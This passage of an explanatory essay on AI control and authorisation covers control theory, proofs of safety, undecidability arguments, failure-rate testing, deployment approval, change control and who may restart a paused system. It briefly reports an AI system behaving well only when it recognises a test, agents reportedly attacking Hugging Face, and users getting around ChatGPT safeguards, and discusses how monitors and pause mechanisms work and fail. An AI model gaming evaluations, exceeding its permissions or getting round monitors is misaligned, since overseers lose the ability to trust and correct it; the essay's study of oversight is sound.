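Subtracting one equation from the other gives d(*x*₁ − *x*₂)/d*t* = −*k*(*x*₁ − *x*₂). The cooling *u* cancels out, so the compressor can't affect the difference between the rooms. If a delivery of warm crates leaves one room at 10°C and the other at 3°C, the agent can't cool the first to 5°C quickly without freezing the second. A more intelligent agent would do no better with the same compressor. If the only thermometer reports the average, 6.5°C, nobody will know that anything is wrong.

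Brcic and Yampolskiy write that controlling a system's inner state is impossible without observability. Textbooks treat controllability and observability as separate properties, but a controller that cannot observe the system's state has no way to choose the right input. Brcic and Yampolskiy also cite a result from information theory that a controller can reduce uncertainty about a system only by as much as the information it has observed.

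Simple equations describe how a cold room behaves, and the room can have a thermometer in every corner. The developer of a large language model has a complete list of the numbers inside it, but no simple equations that predict what it will do with an unfamiliar email.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a looser version of the same approach to systems that contain AI. It treats safety as the work of a controller that keeps a system within set limits, and looks for failures in the controller's rules, its model of the process, its sensors, its actuators and the delays between them. The paper notes that a hazard can arise even when every AI in a system operates exactly as its developers trained it. For example, the rules permit the agent to let the room warm to 7.5°C overnight to save electricity, and permit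 the drivers to open the door for ten minutes each morning. Together, these actions could take the vaccines past 8°C.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes holding AI to the kind of standards that apply to aircraft and nuclear power plants. A safety specification would describe mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model would describe how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier would then produce a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone could audit. The paper compares AI testing with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

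A proof about outcomes requires a world model. Without one, the wholesaler can prove only that every thermostat reading leads to a setting of 8°C or below. With a model of how heat moves through the walls, the door and the crates, it could prove that the vaccines themselves stay below 8°C. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible human behaviours, such as every door opening of up to ten minutes, and proving the result for all of them, so the model doesn't have to predict when a driver will open the door. The proof would not cover a driver who leaves the door open for an hour.

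A proof of this kind establishes that the system meets the specification in the model, but not that the model matches the building or that the specification includes everything the wholesaler cares about. If the specification omits the lower limit of 2°C, an agent that freezes the vaccines still satisfies it. Temperature is easy to specify, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a ban on "harmful" advice from a chatbot is not, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and is disputed in borderline cases.

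They give a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a system with a proof for *n* steps will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*

An agent that adjusts the cooling every five minutes takes 8,640 steps in a 30-day month. The formula guarantees only a 42 per cent chance of a month within the limits if *ε* is one in 10,000, and a 99.1 per cent chance if *ε* is one in a million. The true chance may be higher, since many errors in a model are harmless, but the proof does not show that it is.

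Critics object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because a planner needs to find only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong.

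Dalrymple tried to put the idea into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part of the programme would build software for writing models and checking proofs, a second would use frontier AI to produce the models and train verifiable systems, and a third would demonstrate the result in the real world. Ammann recalls in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan of early 2024 aimed to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical work.

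The programme is now narrower. In late 2025 ARIA shifted effort from the machine-learning part to the software tools, and it has since moved the real-world part towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. ARIA maintains that its core mission, to build a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI, has not changed. The move makes sense because a computer program has a precise meaning and a proof about it needs a much smaller model of the world. But it also makes the gatekeeper for general AI agents more distant.

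Proofs about software are becoming easier to produce. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which DeepMind used AI agents to prove several cryptographic guarantees of Signal, a messaging service. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the system found the flaws and could not complete the proof. The proofs covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app. The AI helped to prove things about ordinary software, which is much easier than proving something about the AI itself.

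### The argument that no guarantee is possible

Some researchers argue that it is mathematically impossible to guarantee what a sufficiently advanced AI will and will not do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

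Suppose someone had a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that always gave the right answer about whether running program *R* on data *D* would harm people. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful. It reaches the harmful part only if *T* stops, so

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = true if and only if *T* halts on *I*

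The function would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such function exists. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input, and conclude that nobody could contain it. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) draws on Turing and on Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable.

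Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists this argument among several that perfect safety is impossible. They conclude that nobody can prove a system 100 per cent safe, partly because of these limits on logic and partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. But they consider probabilistic guarantees attainable. They also observe that Yampolskiy's proof of uncontrollability concerns explicit control, in which a system follows orders literally, and that it applies equally to humans and even to self-control. People run hospitals and airlines with employees whom nobody perfectly controls, so the proof does not show that imperfect control is useless.

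The argument about harm also leaves some ways of preventing harm open. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. A gate that refuses everything it cannot prove harmless does not meet that definition, but it can still prevent the harm, though it will also refuse many harmless programs. Some checks don't need to analyse the program at all, as when the cold room's thermostat rejects a setting of 9°C by comparing two numbers.

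In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but stress that it concerns arbitrary programs. If designers start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, they can build an endless variety of systems with the same guarantee. Melo and colleagues also want every system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps, because its properties are then decidable in principle.

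In principle, one could check a model by trying every possible input, but a 40-character message takes about 320 bits, and there are more combinations of 320 bits than atoms in the observable universe. The preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) describes a more practical design, in which a "judge" function examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. Every output that leaves the system then satisfies the judge, as long as the model always finishes its computation, but the judge is difficult to write. According to the preprint, putting the model in a loop, as an agent does, also breaks the guarantee, because the judge approved single outputs and not the sequence. A counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps makes the safety of the sequence decidable again, but doesn't guarantee it.

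Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this type of reply. They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted programs, for example in train scheduling, but argue that a system so restricted could not help with problems like epidemics or climate change. The theorem does not settle the remaining dispute, which is over how much useful work people can get from systems limited enough to prove things about.

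### Counting failures instead

When a proof is out of reach, a developer can test the system many times and calculate how often it might fail. Suppose the cold-room agent makes 3,000 independent test decisions without an unsafe one. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^3000. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

So the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If the rate were higher, a test with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

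This bound still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million decisions. An agent that makes a decision every five minutes would take nine and a half years to make a million, but a company with an agent in each of 100 cold rooms would get there in five weeks. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver's intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. That distance gives about 63 per cent confidence in the claim, and 95 per cent would take about three million miles.

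The calculation assumes that each trial is independent and has the same chance of failure. If the 3,000 tests are really 100 situations with 30 small variations each, they may tell the developer little more than 100 independent tests, which would raise the bound to about 3 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they would miss half, the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent. A developer who keeps fixing failures and restarting the tests until a run has none cannot treat that last run as if it were the only one.

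Above all, the tests have to resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make the earlier miles a poor guide to later safety. An average failure rate is also a poor guide to how a system will perform when people are searching for inputs that make it fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that can recognise a test could also behave well only during tests, and more trials of the same type would not reveal this.

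Combining separate safeguards can give much stronger bounds than testing one for longer. If the agent's own controls and a backup alarm each fail at most once in 1,000 times, and their failures are independent, they will fail together at most once in a million times. But if they read the same thermometer and it sticks at 5°C, the alarm will stay silent while the vaccines spoil.

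## In what sense does deciding who may authorise and deploy a system control it?

A test can show that a system probably fails less than once in 1,000 decisions, but someone still has to judge whether that is good enough. Procedural authorisation determines who makes that judgement.

Suppose a housing association with 6,000 flats wants an AI agent to read tenants' repair requests, judge how urgent each one is and book a contractor. The requests range from a broken cupboard door, which can wait a month, to a smell of gas, which needs a response within the hour. Under the association's rules, nobody may use the agent until the operations director has authorised it.

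US federal agencies follow a similar rule for their computer systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the procedure in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). According to NIST's FAQ, an agency needs a valid "authorization to operate" both to start a system and to keep it running. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the chief information officer makes this decision and has to determine whether the risks are acceptable. Rise8, a software company that works with the US government, lists denial as one of four formal decisions. The others are permission to operate a system, to use one that another organisation runs, and to rely on safeguards that several systems share.

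### The steps of a permission

At the housing association, the procedure starts with a request in which the repairs manager names the agent and describes what it will do. Without requests, the director cannot know which agents her staff are using. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running. They treat the figure as rough because the survey was done for a vendor of control tools.

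Next, the manager supplies evidence, such as the agent's results on 2,000 old repair requests, so that the director doesn't have to rely on a sales presentation. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certification scheme in which each policy lists the kinds of evidence an applicant must supply, and a missing item leads to denial or to review by a person. Software stores a digital fingerprint of every document so that any later change to the evidence can be detected.

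The scheme then scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk (*R*), alignment (*A*), effects on third parties (*E*), human control (*C*) and auditability (*T*). It approves the deployment only if

min(*R*, *A*, *E*, *C*, *T*) ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is the pass mark for that country and field. If the pass mark is 70 and the repair agent scores 92, 88, 81, 55 and 90, its average is 81, but it fails because of the 55 for human control. The rule works only if a high score for risk means that the risk is low, whereas Saparning defines that score as the expected probability and severity of harm. This is easy to fix. It is harder to see how anyone would turn a repair agent's effects on its tenants into a single number, and a precise pass mark could make a guess look like a measurement.

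Before the director decides, somebody should try to show that the evidence is wrong. A gas engineer might point out that the 2,000 old requests all came from one summer, when few boilers were running. Rosenbacke and colleagues want this challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on approval. They also want the record to show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the objection. An objection filed after the launch shows that somebody disagreed, but it comes too late to affect the decision.

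The decision belongs to a named person, because when a committee of nine approves an agent, each member can assume that another member read the test results. Naming the director also stops the repairs manager from asking one executive after another until somebody agrees.

An authorisation needs a scope and may carry conditions. The director might permit the agent to book jobs under £500 on two estates, on condition that any message mentioning gas goes straight to a person. These limits prevent permission to book small jobs, such as fixing cupboard doors, from gradually being extended to boilers.

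The record contains the request, the evidence, the objections, the decision and its limits, which prevents people from remembering the decision differently after something goes wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a later review should judge the decision on what the director knew when she made it, not on how it turned out. If she could be blamed for every bad result, she could protect herself by refusing every request, including one for an agent that would have got hundreds of boilers repaired sooner.

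A permission should also have an expiry date. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend one for every agent, because an agent keeps carrying out its instruction after the person who wanted the work has changed jobs. The director can revoke her permission before that date, for example if the agent has twice missed a gas leak. Renewing the permission is a new decision and raises separate problems.

### What happens without a decision

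Every procedure also needs a default that applies until someone decides. NIST's default is that a system may not run without a valid authorisation. Other rules let people go ahead until somebody objects. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) contrasts two American examples of the time. A drug company had to prove that its product was safe before selling it, whereas the government had to prove that a chemical was dangerous to keep it off the market.

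The choice of default matters most when there are more requests than anyone can examine. Suppose the housing association's staff propose 40 new uses of AI in a year, the director has time to examine 25, and one proposal in five is unsafe. Of the 15 she never reaches, about three are unsafe and 12 are sound. Refusing these by default would deny tenants about 12 useful services, while permitting them by default would let about three unsafe ones go live unexamined.

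The default also affects how people behave while a request is waiting. If the default is refusal, the repairs manager has a reason to send the director everything she needs, because he wants a quick decision. A missing test report does him no harm if the default is permission, because he already has his agent.

A default protects people only where the rule applies. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, covers how large banks should manage the risks of the models they use. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. It therefore does not establish whether a bank's AI agent may start work before anyone has checked it.

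### The right to act and the ability to act

The repair agent's right to book contractors is separate from its ability to book them, which depends on having a login to the association's booking software. If the IT department gave the agent a login for testing and never cancelled it, the agent can still book plumbers after the director has refused permission. If she gives permission but IT never creates a login, the agent has the right to book plumbers but can't do it.

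A permission requirement that exists only on paper still has some effect. Most employees follow rules most of the time, and those who don't can lose their jobs. An insurer can refuse to pay for damage that an unapproved agent caused. Because these consequences fall on people, they give the repairs manager a reason not to switch the agent on, but they don't restrain an agent that is already running.

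The association can use a technical lock to make the agent's ability to act depend on permission. One kind is a credential, a digital pass that the booking software checks before it accepts a job. The director's approval could generate a pass that works only on two estates, for jobs under £500, until 30 June. Another is a cryptographic key, which she uses to sign the approved version of the agent so that the server will not run any other. A third is a release gate, which keeps each new version of the software out of live use until a named person has confirmed it.

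Saparning's scheme would issue a signed certificate that hospitals, insurers and regulators could look up to find out easily whether a system has permission. The scheme stops an unauthorised system only if software checks for a certificate and refuses to continue without one. Even then, revoking a certificate has no effect until the next check. If the booking software checks once a day at midnight and the director revokes the certificate at nine in the morning, the agent can go on booking contractors for 15 hours.

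A lock, like any automatic check, can't enforce a vague limit, such as a restriction to "routine" jobs. Its effectiveness also depends on who administers it. If an IT administrator can create a pass without the director's approval, he is able to permit agents even if the rules give him no right to. And if only the developer can cancel a pass, the director has to reach the developer to exercise the right to revoke.

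### An operator who did not write the code

A recent case shows what control one person can keep by deciding what goes live. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied a software platform, written by Claude agents, that handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking for a healthcare practice. The woman who runs the project has no formal training in software engineering and could not have built the platform herself. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

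She would describe a feature and approve or revise the agent's plan for it. The agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a second agent that had not seen the first one's conversation reviewed the result. The change then went to a private copy of the platform for her to try, and reached the live system only after she explicitly approved it. She also decided which lessons from each session went into the rulebook that agents read at the start of the next one. So she delegated the coding and most of the technical review, but decided herself which changes and lessons to keep.

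The system's architecture and file permissions blocked the agents from accessing live patient data, so this limit did not depend on the agents obeying an instruction. Ferris and Bonilla do not say whether a technical gate also enforced the requirement that she approve new versions, or whether the agents just followed that rule.

Her approval worked well for things she could see. If a scheduling page was confusing, she found out by using it. But she couldn't see whether a backup was usable, so she depended on reports from other software, some of which were misleading. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and produced no error. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 20 out of 100 checks never run and 76 of the other 80 pass, such a report shows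 95 per cent, although only 76 of the 100 checks have passed.

The most serious incident occurred when a monitor misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, disrupting the practice's work. People can approve every change to a system without approving everything it later does by itself.

The operator responded by having agents recreate a known failure to see whether the check would catch it. Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with four outside lists of security concerns and requirements, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. They caution that this does not show the platform is secure, and that an operator who helped design her own controls may judge them too kindly. The study also covers only one case and does not show what would have happened under a different arrangement.

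### How much does a second approval add?

An organisation that doubts one reviewer can ask for two. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults. If they work independently, both miss the same fault in

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1 per cent of cases. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, the first reviewer lets 100 through and the second catches 90 of them.

Now suppose the second reviewer is busy and simply follows the first one's verdict half the time. In that half, the pair miss 10 per cent of faults, and in the other half they miss 1 per cent:

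(0.5 × 0.10) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.055

Together, the two reviewers miss 5.5 per cent of the 1,000 faulty changes, so 55 go live instead of the 10 expected if they judged independently. The form carries two signatures in either case. Even a little copying lets substantially more faulty changes through. To keep the joint miss rate at 2 per cent or less, the second reviewer can follow the first in no more than about one case in nine.

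Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. Suppose that neither reviewer can recognise a certain 5 per cent of faults, and that each independently misses some of the rest, so that each misses 10 per cent in total. Together they miss about 5.3 per cent, almost as many as when one copied the other half the time. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge this possibility in their case, because the reviewing agents belonged to the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code. Keeping the first agent's conversation from the second prevents copying but does not help them find faults that neither can recognise. For difficult decisions, the operator also consulted models from Google and OpenAI, which answered without seeing each other's replies. That probably helps, although models from different companies may have learnt some of the same errors from similar data.

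A second reviewer can also make the first one careless. If each relies on the other and so misses 30 per cent of faults, and their misses are independent, together they miss 9 per cent, which is hardly better than one careful person. If either can block a change, two reviewers also wrongly block more sound changes than one would. When each wrongly refuses 5 per cent, again independently, the pair block 9.75 per cent.

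These figures concern honest mistakes. Requiring two approvals can also prevent one person from acting alone, which is the purpose of two-person rules for nuclear weapons. This protection depends more on the two approvers being unlikely to conspire than on their noticing different faults.

### Is this control?

Manheim and Homewood would say that the housing director's decision is not control. They reserve the word for operational measures that prevent failures before or during deployment, such as a programmed limit or a person who approves each action. They class policy and governance as oversight, along with audits and reviews before deployment, because finding a problem doesn't prevent it. An auditor may discover that the repair agent overlooks gas leaks, but the tenants are no safer until somebody changes the agent or keeps it switched off.

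This is useful because it stops a company from counting a signature as a safeguard. It is harder to apply when the director refuses permission and everyone obeys. Her decision is then the reason the agent never runs, and so never overlooks a gas leak. Manheim and Homewood could reply that the control lay in withholding the login and that her decision only triggered it. But if her approval creates the login automatically, the governance decision and the operational measure are a single act, which their distinction would split in two.

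Herman (1981), whom Manheim and Homewood quote through a study of company boards, defines control more broadly, as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". The director can do all of these through a permission. She initiates the agent's work by approving it, constrains and circumscribes it by setting conditions and scope, and terminates it by revoking her approval.

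The important word in that definition is "capacity", because formal authority does not always provide it. In *Differentiating control, monitoring and oversight* (2017), the study that Manheim and Homewood drew on, Cullen and Brennan interviewed 25 directors of investment funds and held a focus group. They found that the promoters, the firms that set up the funds and attract the investors, did the controlling and monitoring. The boards had legal responsibility but limited power, although shareholders and regulators generally assume that such boards control their funds. The housing director could be in the same position. She may have the right to refuse but no real chance of doing so if the chief executive has already announced the agent and dismissed the call-centre staff.

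Rosenbacke and colleagues' "institutional control" addresses this by requiring information, independence and time as well as authority. They accept that it depends on technical control, since a director with all four still can't stop an agent that nobody can switch off. They largely agree with Manheim and Homewood, and both would find fault with an association that had only a signed form. They differ over an association with a perfect lock and a director who is afraid to use it. It has a control measure in Manheim and Homewood's sense but lacks institutional control. Whether a dangerous agent would be kept off depends on both the lock and the director.

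### Steering without giving orders

Political scientists have made a bolder claim for procedures. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (1987) treats oversight and administrative procedures as two kinds of control, almost the reverse of Manheim and Homewood's scheme. The paper examines how elected politicians who have little time to watch government agencies can still get them to do what they want. The three argue, there and again in 1989, that politicians can design the procedure so that an agency tends towards the decisions they would have chosen, even if they never learn what it is doing.

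Procedures shape decisions partly by determining whose information counts. If the housing association requires every request to include comments from a gas engineer and the tenants' panel, safety and tenants' convenience will carry more weight, even though the board has not ordered a particular outcome. The burden of proof has a similar effect, because whoever bears it loses when the evidence is unclear.

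The other effect comes from delay. McCubbins and colleagues argue that politicians often cannot reverse an agency's decision once it has taken effect, even if they notice it immediately. Suppose the House, the Senate and the President want factories to cut pollution by 20, 50 and 60 per cent, and agree on 45. The agency orders 58 instead. The House and the Senate want to return to 45, but the President prefers 58 and can veto the change. A procedure that makes the agency announce its plans and hear objections gives all three time to act while 45 is still the policy.

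The same thing can happen with AI. Before the repair agent starts, the director only has to refuse approval. A year after it starts, the call centre has closed, the finance department has spent the savings, and several managers will oppose going back. This is a good reason to decide before deployment, whether or not one calls that decision control.

The evidence that procedures steer agencies is mixed. Woods surveyed administrators in American states and found that those whose agencies had to carry out regulatory analyses, such as cost-benefit tests, thought elected politicians had less influence over the rules. The survey measured perceptions, and a correlation can't show that the analyses caused the difference. But requiring an analysis may well shift influence from the politicians who require it to the experts who write it. A housing association that asks for a long technical report could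 likewise end up following whoever can write one.

The theory also has limits when applied to AI. Agencies respond to procedures because their staff care about budgets, court cases and careers. Developers and deployers have similar concerns, so a procedure can steer them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) points out that theories of delegation usually assume an agent with its own interests, which incentives can align. It argues that the problem with an AI agent is misalignment and drift in its behaviour, so people have to write down what a human employee would pick up from colleagues.

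Baum and colleagues illustrate what they call "anticipatory oversight" with an AI secretary that answers a researcher's email. Checking every message would defeat the purpose of having it, so the researcher sets out rules, values and the situations in which it must ask her, then inspects what it did and revises the instructions. Manheim and Homewood would count much of this as control, since it sets operational limits in advance. The labels matter less than the four points where Baum and colleagues expect failures: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. For the repair agent, the director might forget that a broken lift is an emergency for a tenant in a wheelchair. A programmer might translate "vulnerable tenants" as "tenants over 75". The agent might ignore a correct rule, or the person who reads the logs might miss the error.

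### When the approval is in order and the use is not

The most familiar complaint is that approval becomes a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person to meet a formal requirement but are not designed to take account of that person's judgement. If the housing director has signed 60 requests without changing one, they may all have been excellent, or she may not be reading them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of refusals. However, trivial changes can easily inflate the count of changed decisions. The association could also slip in a request with a known fault, as Ferris and Bonilla's operator did with her software checks, and see whether the director finds it.

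Sometimes the approval process is serious but doesn't affect what people do. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on institutional theory, according to which organisations may adopt a procedure because it makes them look legitimate and then carry on as before. The housing association might have a good approval form while its caretakers use a free chatbot to decide which leaks are urgent. A technical lock helps with systems that need the association's own logins, but not with a chatbot on a caretaker's phone. To find such chatbots, somebody has to compare the list of approved systems with what staff are using, and staff have to be able to admit using unapproved ones without being punished.

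An approval can also remain formally valid after the system or its use has changed. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes a tool that a company adopts to support decisions but that ends up making them because people defer to its output. Another company buys a model to summarise documents and then uses it to rank them. A provider's routine update can change a system's behaviour without prompting a new review. In Manheim and Homewood's example, the safety of a self-driving car may depend on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain, and that safeguard disappears if parents start using the car to send their children to school alone.

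Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still plays its approved role. She would also treat important model updates, changes of provider and new connections to other software as possible reasons to reopen the approval. This takes an organisation more work than filing the original form, because nobody notifies the director when staff change how they use the system. Suppose the repair agent's urgency ratings were meant only to set the order of jobs, but housing officers have begun to refuse any repair it rates as low. The software is the same, every booking is under £500, and the permission runs until 30 June. The director will learn of the new use only if she asks the officers how they decide, or if a tenant complains.

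## When does a changed, stopped or repeated run need fresh permission?

The housing director approved a specific agent for a specific job. Her permission covers the system running today only if it is still the one she approved, so somebody has to be able to check whether it is.

This is difficult partly because someone must first decide what counts as the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers draw a boundary around the parts for which the designer is responsible and treat everything outside it as the environment. A boundary that is too narrow leaves out some risks, while one that is too wide makes the designer responsible for things nobody on the project controls. The engineers then state the conditions in which they claim the system is safe, known as the operational design domain.

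Suppose a hospital uses an AI program that marks suspected wrist fractures on X-rays of adults. A digital fingerprint of the model file would show whether anyone had altered the model, but not that the hospital had bought a new make of scanner whose darker images confuse the program, or that doctors had stopped looking at X-rays the program left unmarked. Manheim and Homewood point out that control relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. They argue that designers can't build controls that limit failures if the context changes or nothing constrains the system's scope.

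### When the system has changed

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. After that, only a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. If every change required one, the hospital would have to keep using a system with known faults while it waited for approval. A change is substantial if the provider, usually the developer, did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment even if the same hospital goes on using the system.

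For systems that continue to learn after they go into use, the Act doesn't count changes as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. If the hospital, rather than the provider, substantially modifies the program by retraining it on its own X-rays, the hospital takes over the provider's duties, including the assessment.

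The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a more detailed version of the same idea to medical devices. A developer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But it can get a range of later changes approved in advance by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" with its first application. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the developer will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. The developer can make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

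Suppose the plan for the wrist program permits retraining every three months on X-rays of adults, including images from two named makes of scanner. On a set of test images, each new version must find at least 92 per cent of the fractures and correctly clear at least 88 per cent of the healthy wrists. The developer retrains the program on images from one of those makes. The new version finds 94 per cent of the fractures and clears 90 per cent of the healthy wrists, so the developer can release it without asking the FDA. If it had cleared only 85 per cent of the healthy wrists, the hospital would have had to keep the old version, even though the plan permits this type of retraining.

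In July the developer wants to offer the program for children. A child's growth plates, the soft areas where bones lengthen, can look like fractures on an X-ray. The developer needs a new authorisation because the plan doesn't cover children. This would be true even if the new version passed every test in the plan, since all the test images show adults. The developer would also need a new authorisation if it kept the same code and only changed the leaflet to say that the program was suitable for children.

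A badly written plan can permit a slow decline. If it required only that each version be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could reduce the share of fractures the program finds from 94 per cent to 84 per cent. The fixed minimum of 92 per cent prevents this. A developer could also keep retraining until a version passed by luck. If an inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the developer tries 20 of them with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. The plan should limit the number of attempts or require fresh test images.

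Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list in advance everything a new version of the underlying model will do differently. A deployer can instead check what the agent is doing now. Erpenbach wants board reports to identify the decisions a system currently influences, as well as its technical specification. Reviews can also take place both after specified events and at fixed intervals, which helps catch changes that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's most capable models under EU and Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to reconsider its reports on these models at least every six months, and has to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

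### Who may restart a stopped system?

One night a radiographer sees the program clear a wrist that is plainly broken, so she stops the program. In the morning her manager has forty patients waiting and wants the program turned back on.

A sign of trouble was enough to justify stopping the program, but before it is restarted, someone has to know what went wrong and have good reason to think it won't happen again. The radiographer may not know whether the fault lay in the model, the scanner or the connection between them. If she stopped the program needlessly, doctors had to read the X-rays without it for a night, but if the manager restarts it too early, patients may go home with untreated fractures.

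Letting many people stop a system but few restart it can reduce the risk of running it with a fault. Suppose ten people work in a department, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a fault. If any of them may stop the program, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 per cent. Suppose each also has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly believing that the fault is gone. If any of them may restart the program, the chance of a premature restart is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent, because the least cautious person decides. If only one named person may restart it, the chance is 10 per cent. That person should have access to the engineers' findings and should not be the manager responsible for clearing the backlog of work.

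Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without punishment. OpenAI applies a similar principle to serious alerts about its models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Restarting can take much longer. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI assessed each paused workload before letting it resume.

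OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a looser arrangement for models that work alone for long periods. An automated monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if they judge the alert to be false. This saves time when the monitor is wrong, but the user is waiting for the result and so has a reason to dismiss the alert. For serious alerts, having someone else decide would be safer.

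Before a restart, somebody should recreate the failure and check whether the repair prevents it. OpenAI did something similar after it paused access to the long-running model. It added safeguards and replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. Replaying old failures can't show how the model will behave in new situations, so it makes sense to restart with a narrower scope.

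Ideally, someone other than the repairer checks the repair. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the fixes. A repair is also a change, so if the developer fixes the wrist program in a way that its plan doesn't cover, the program may need a new authorisation as well as a successful replay.

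Setting the conditions for a restart in advance helps, because a manager with forty patients waiting will be tempted to accept whatever evidence is available. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each AI laboratory to publish in advance what it must complete before its next consequential step. Their examples are specified evaluations, a review of serious incidents, and a decision to resolve or explicitly accept each known uncertainty.

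If stopping the program is easy but no rule covers restarting it, anyone can undo the radiographer's decision. Many servers automatically restart a program that ends unexpectedly, so if she kills the process, it may be running again before she can phone anyone. The program may also stay off for weeks because nobody knows who is entitled to switch it on. After that, she may hesitate to stop it the next time she sees a missed fracture.

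### Safety arguments before training continues

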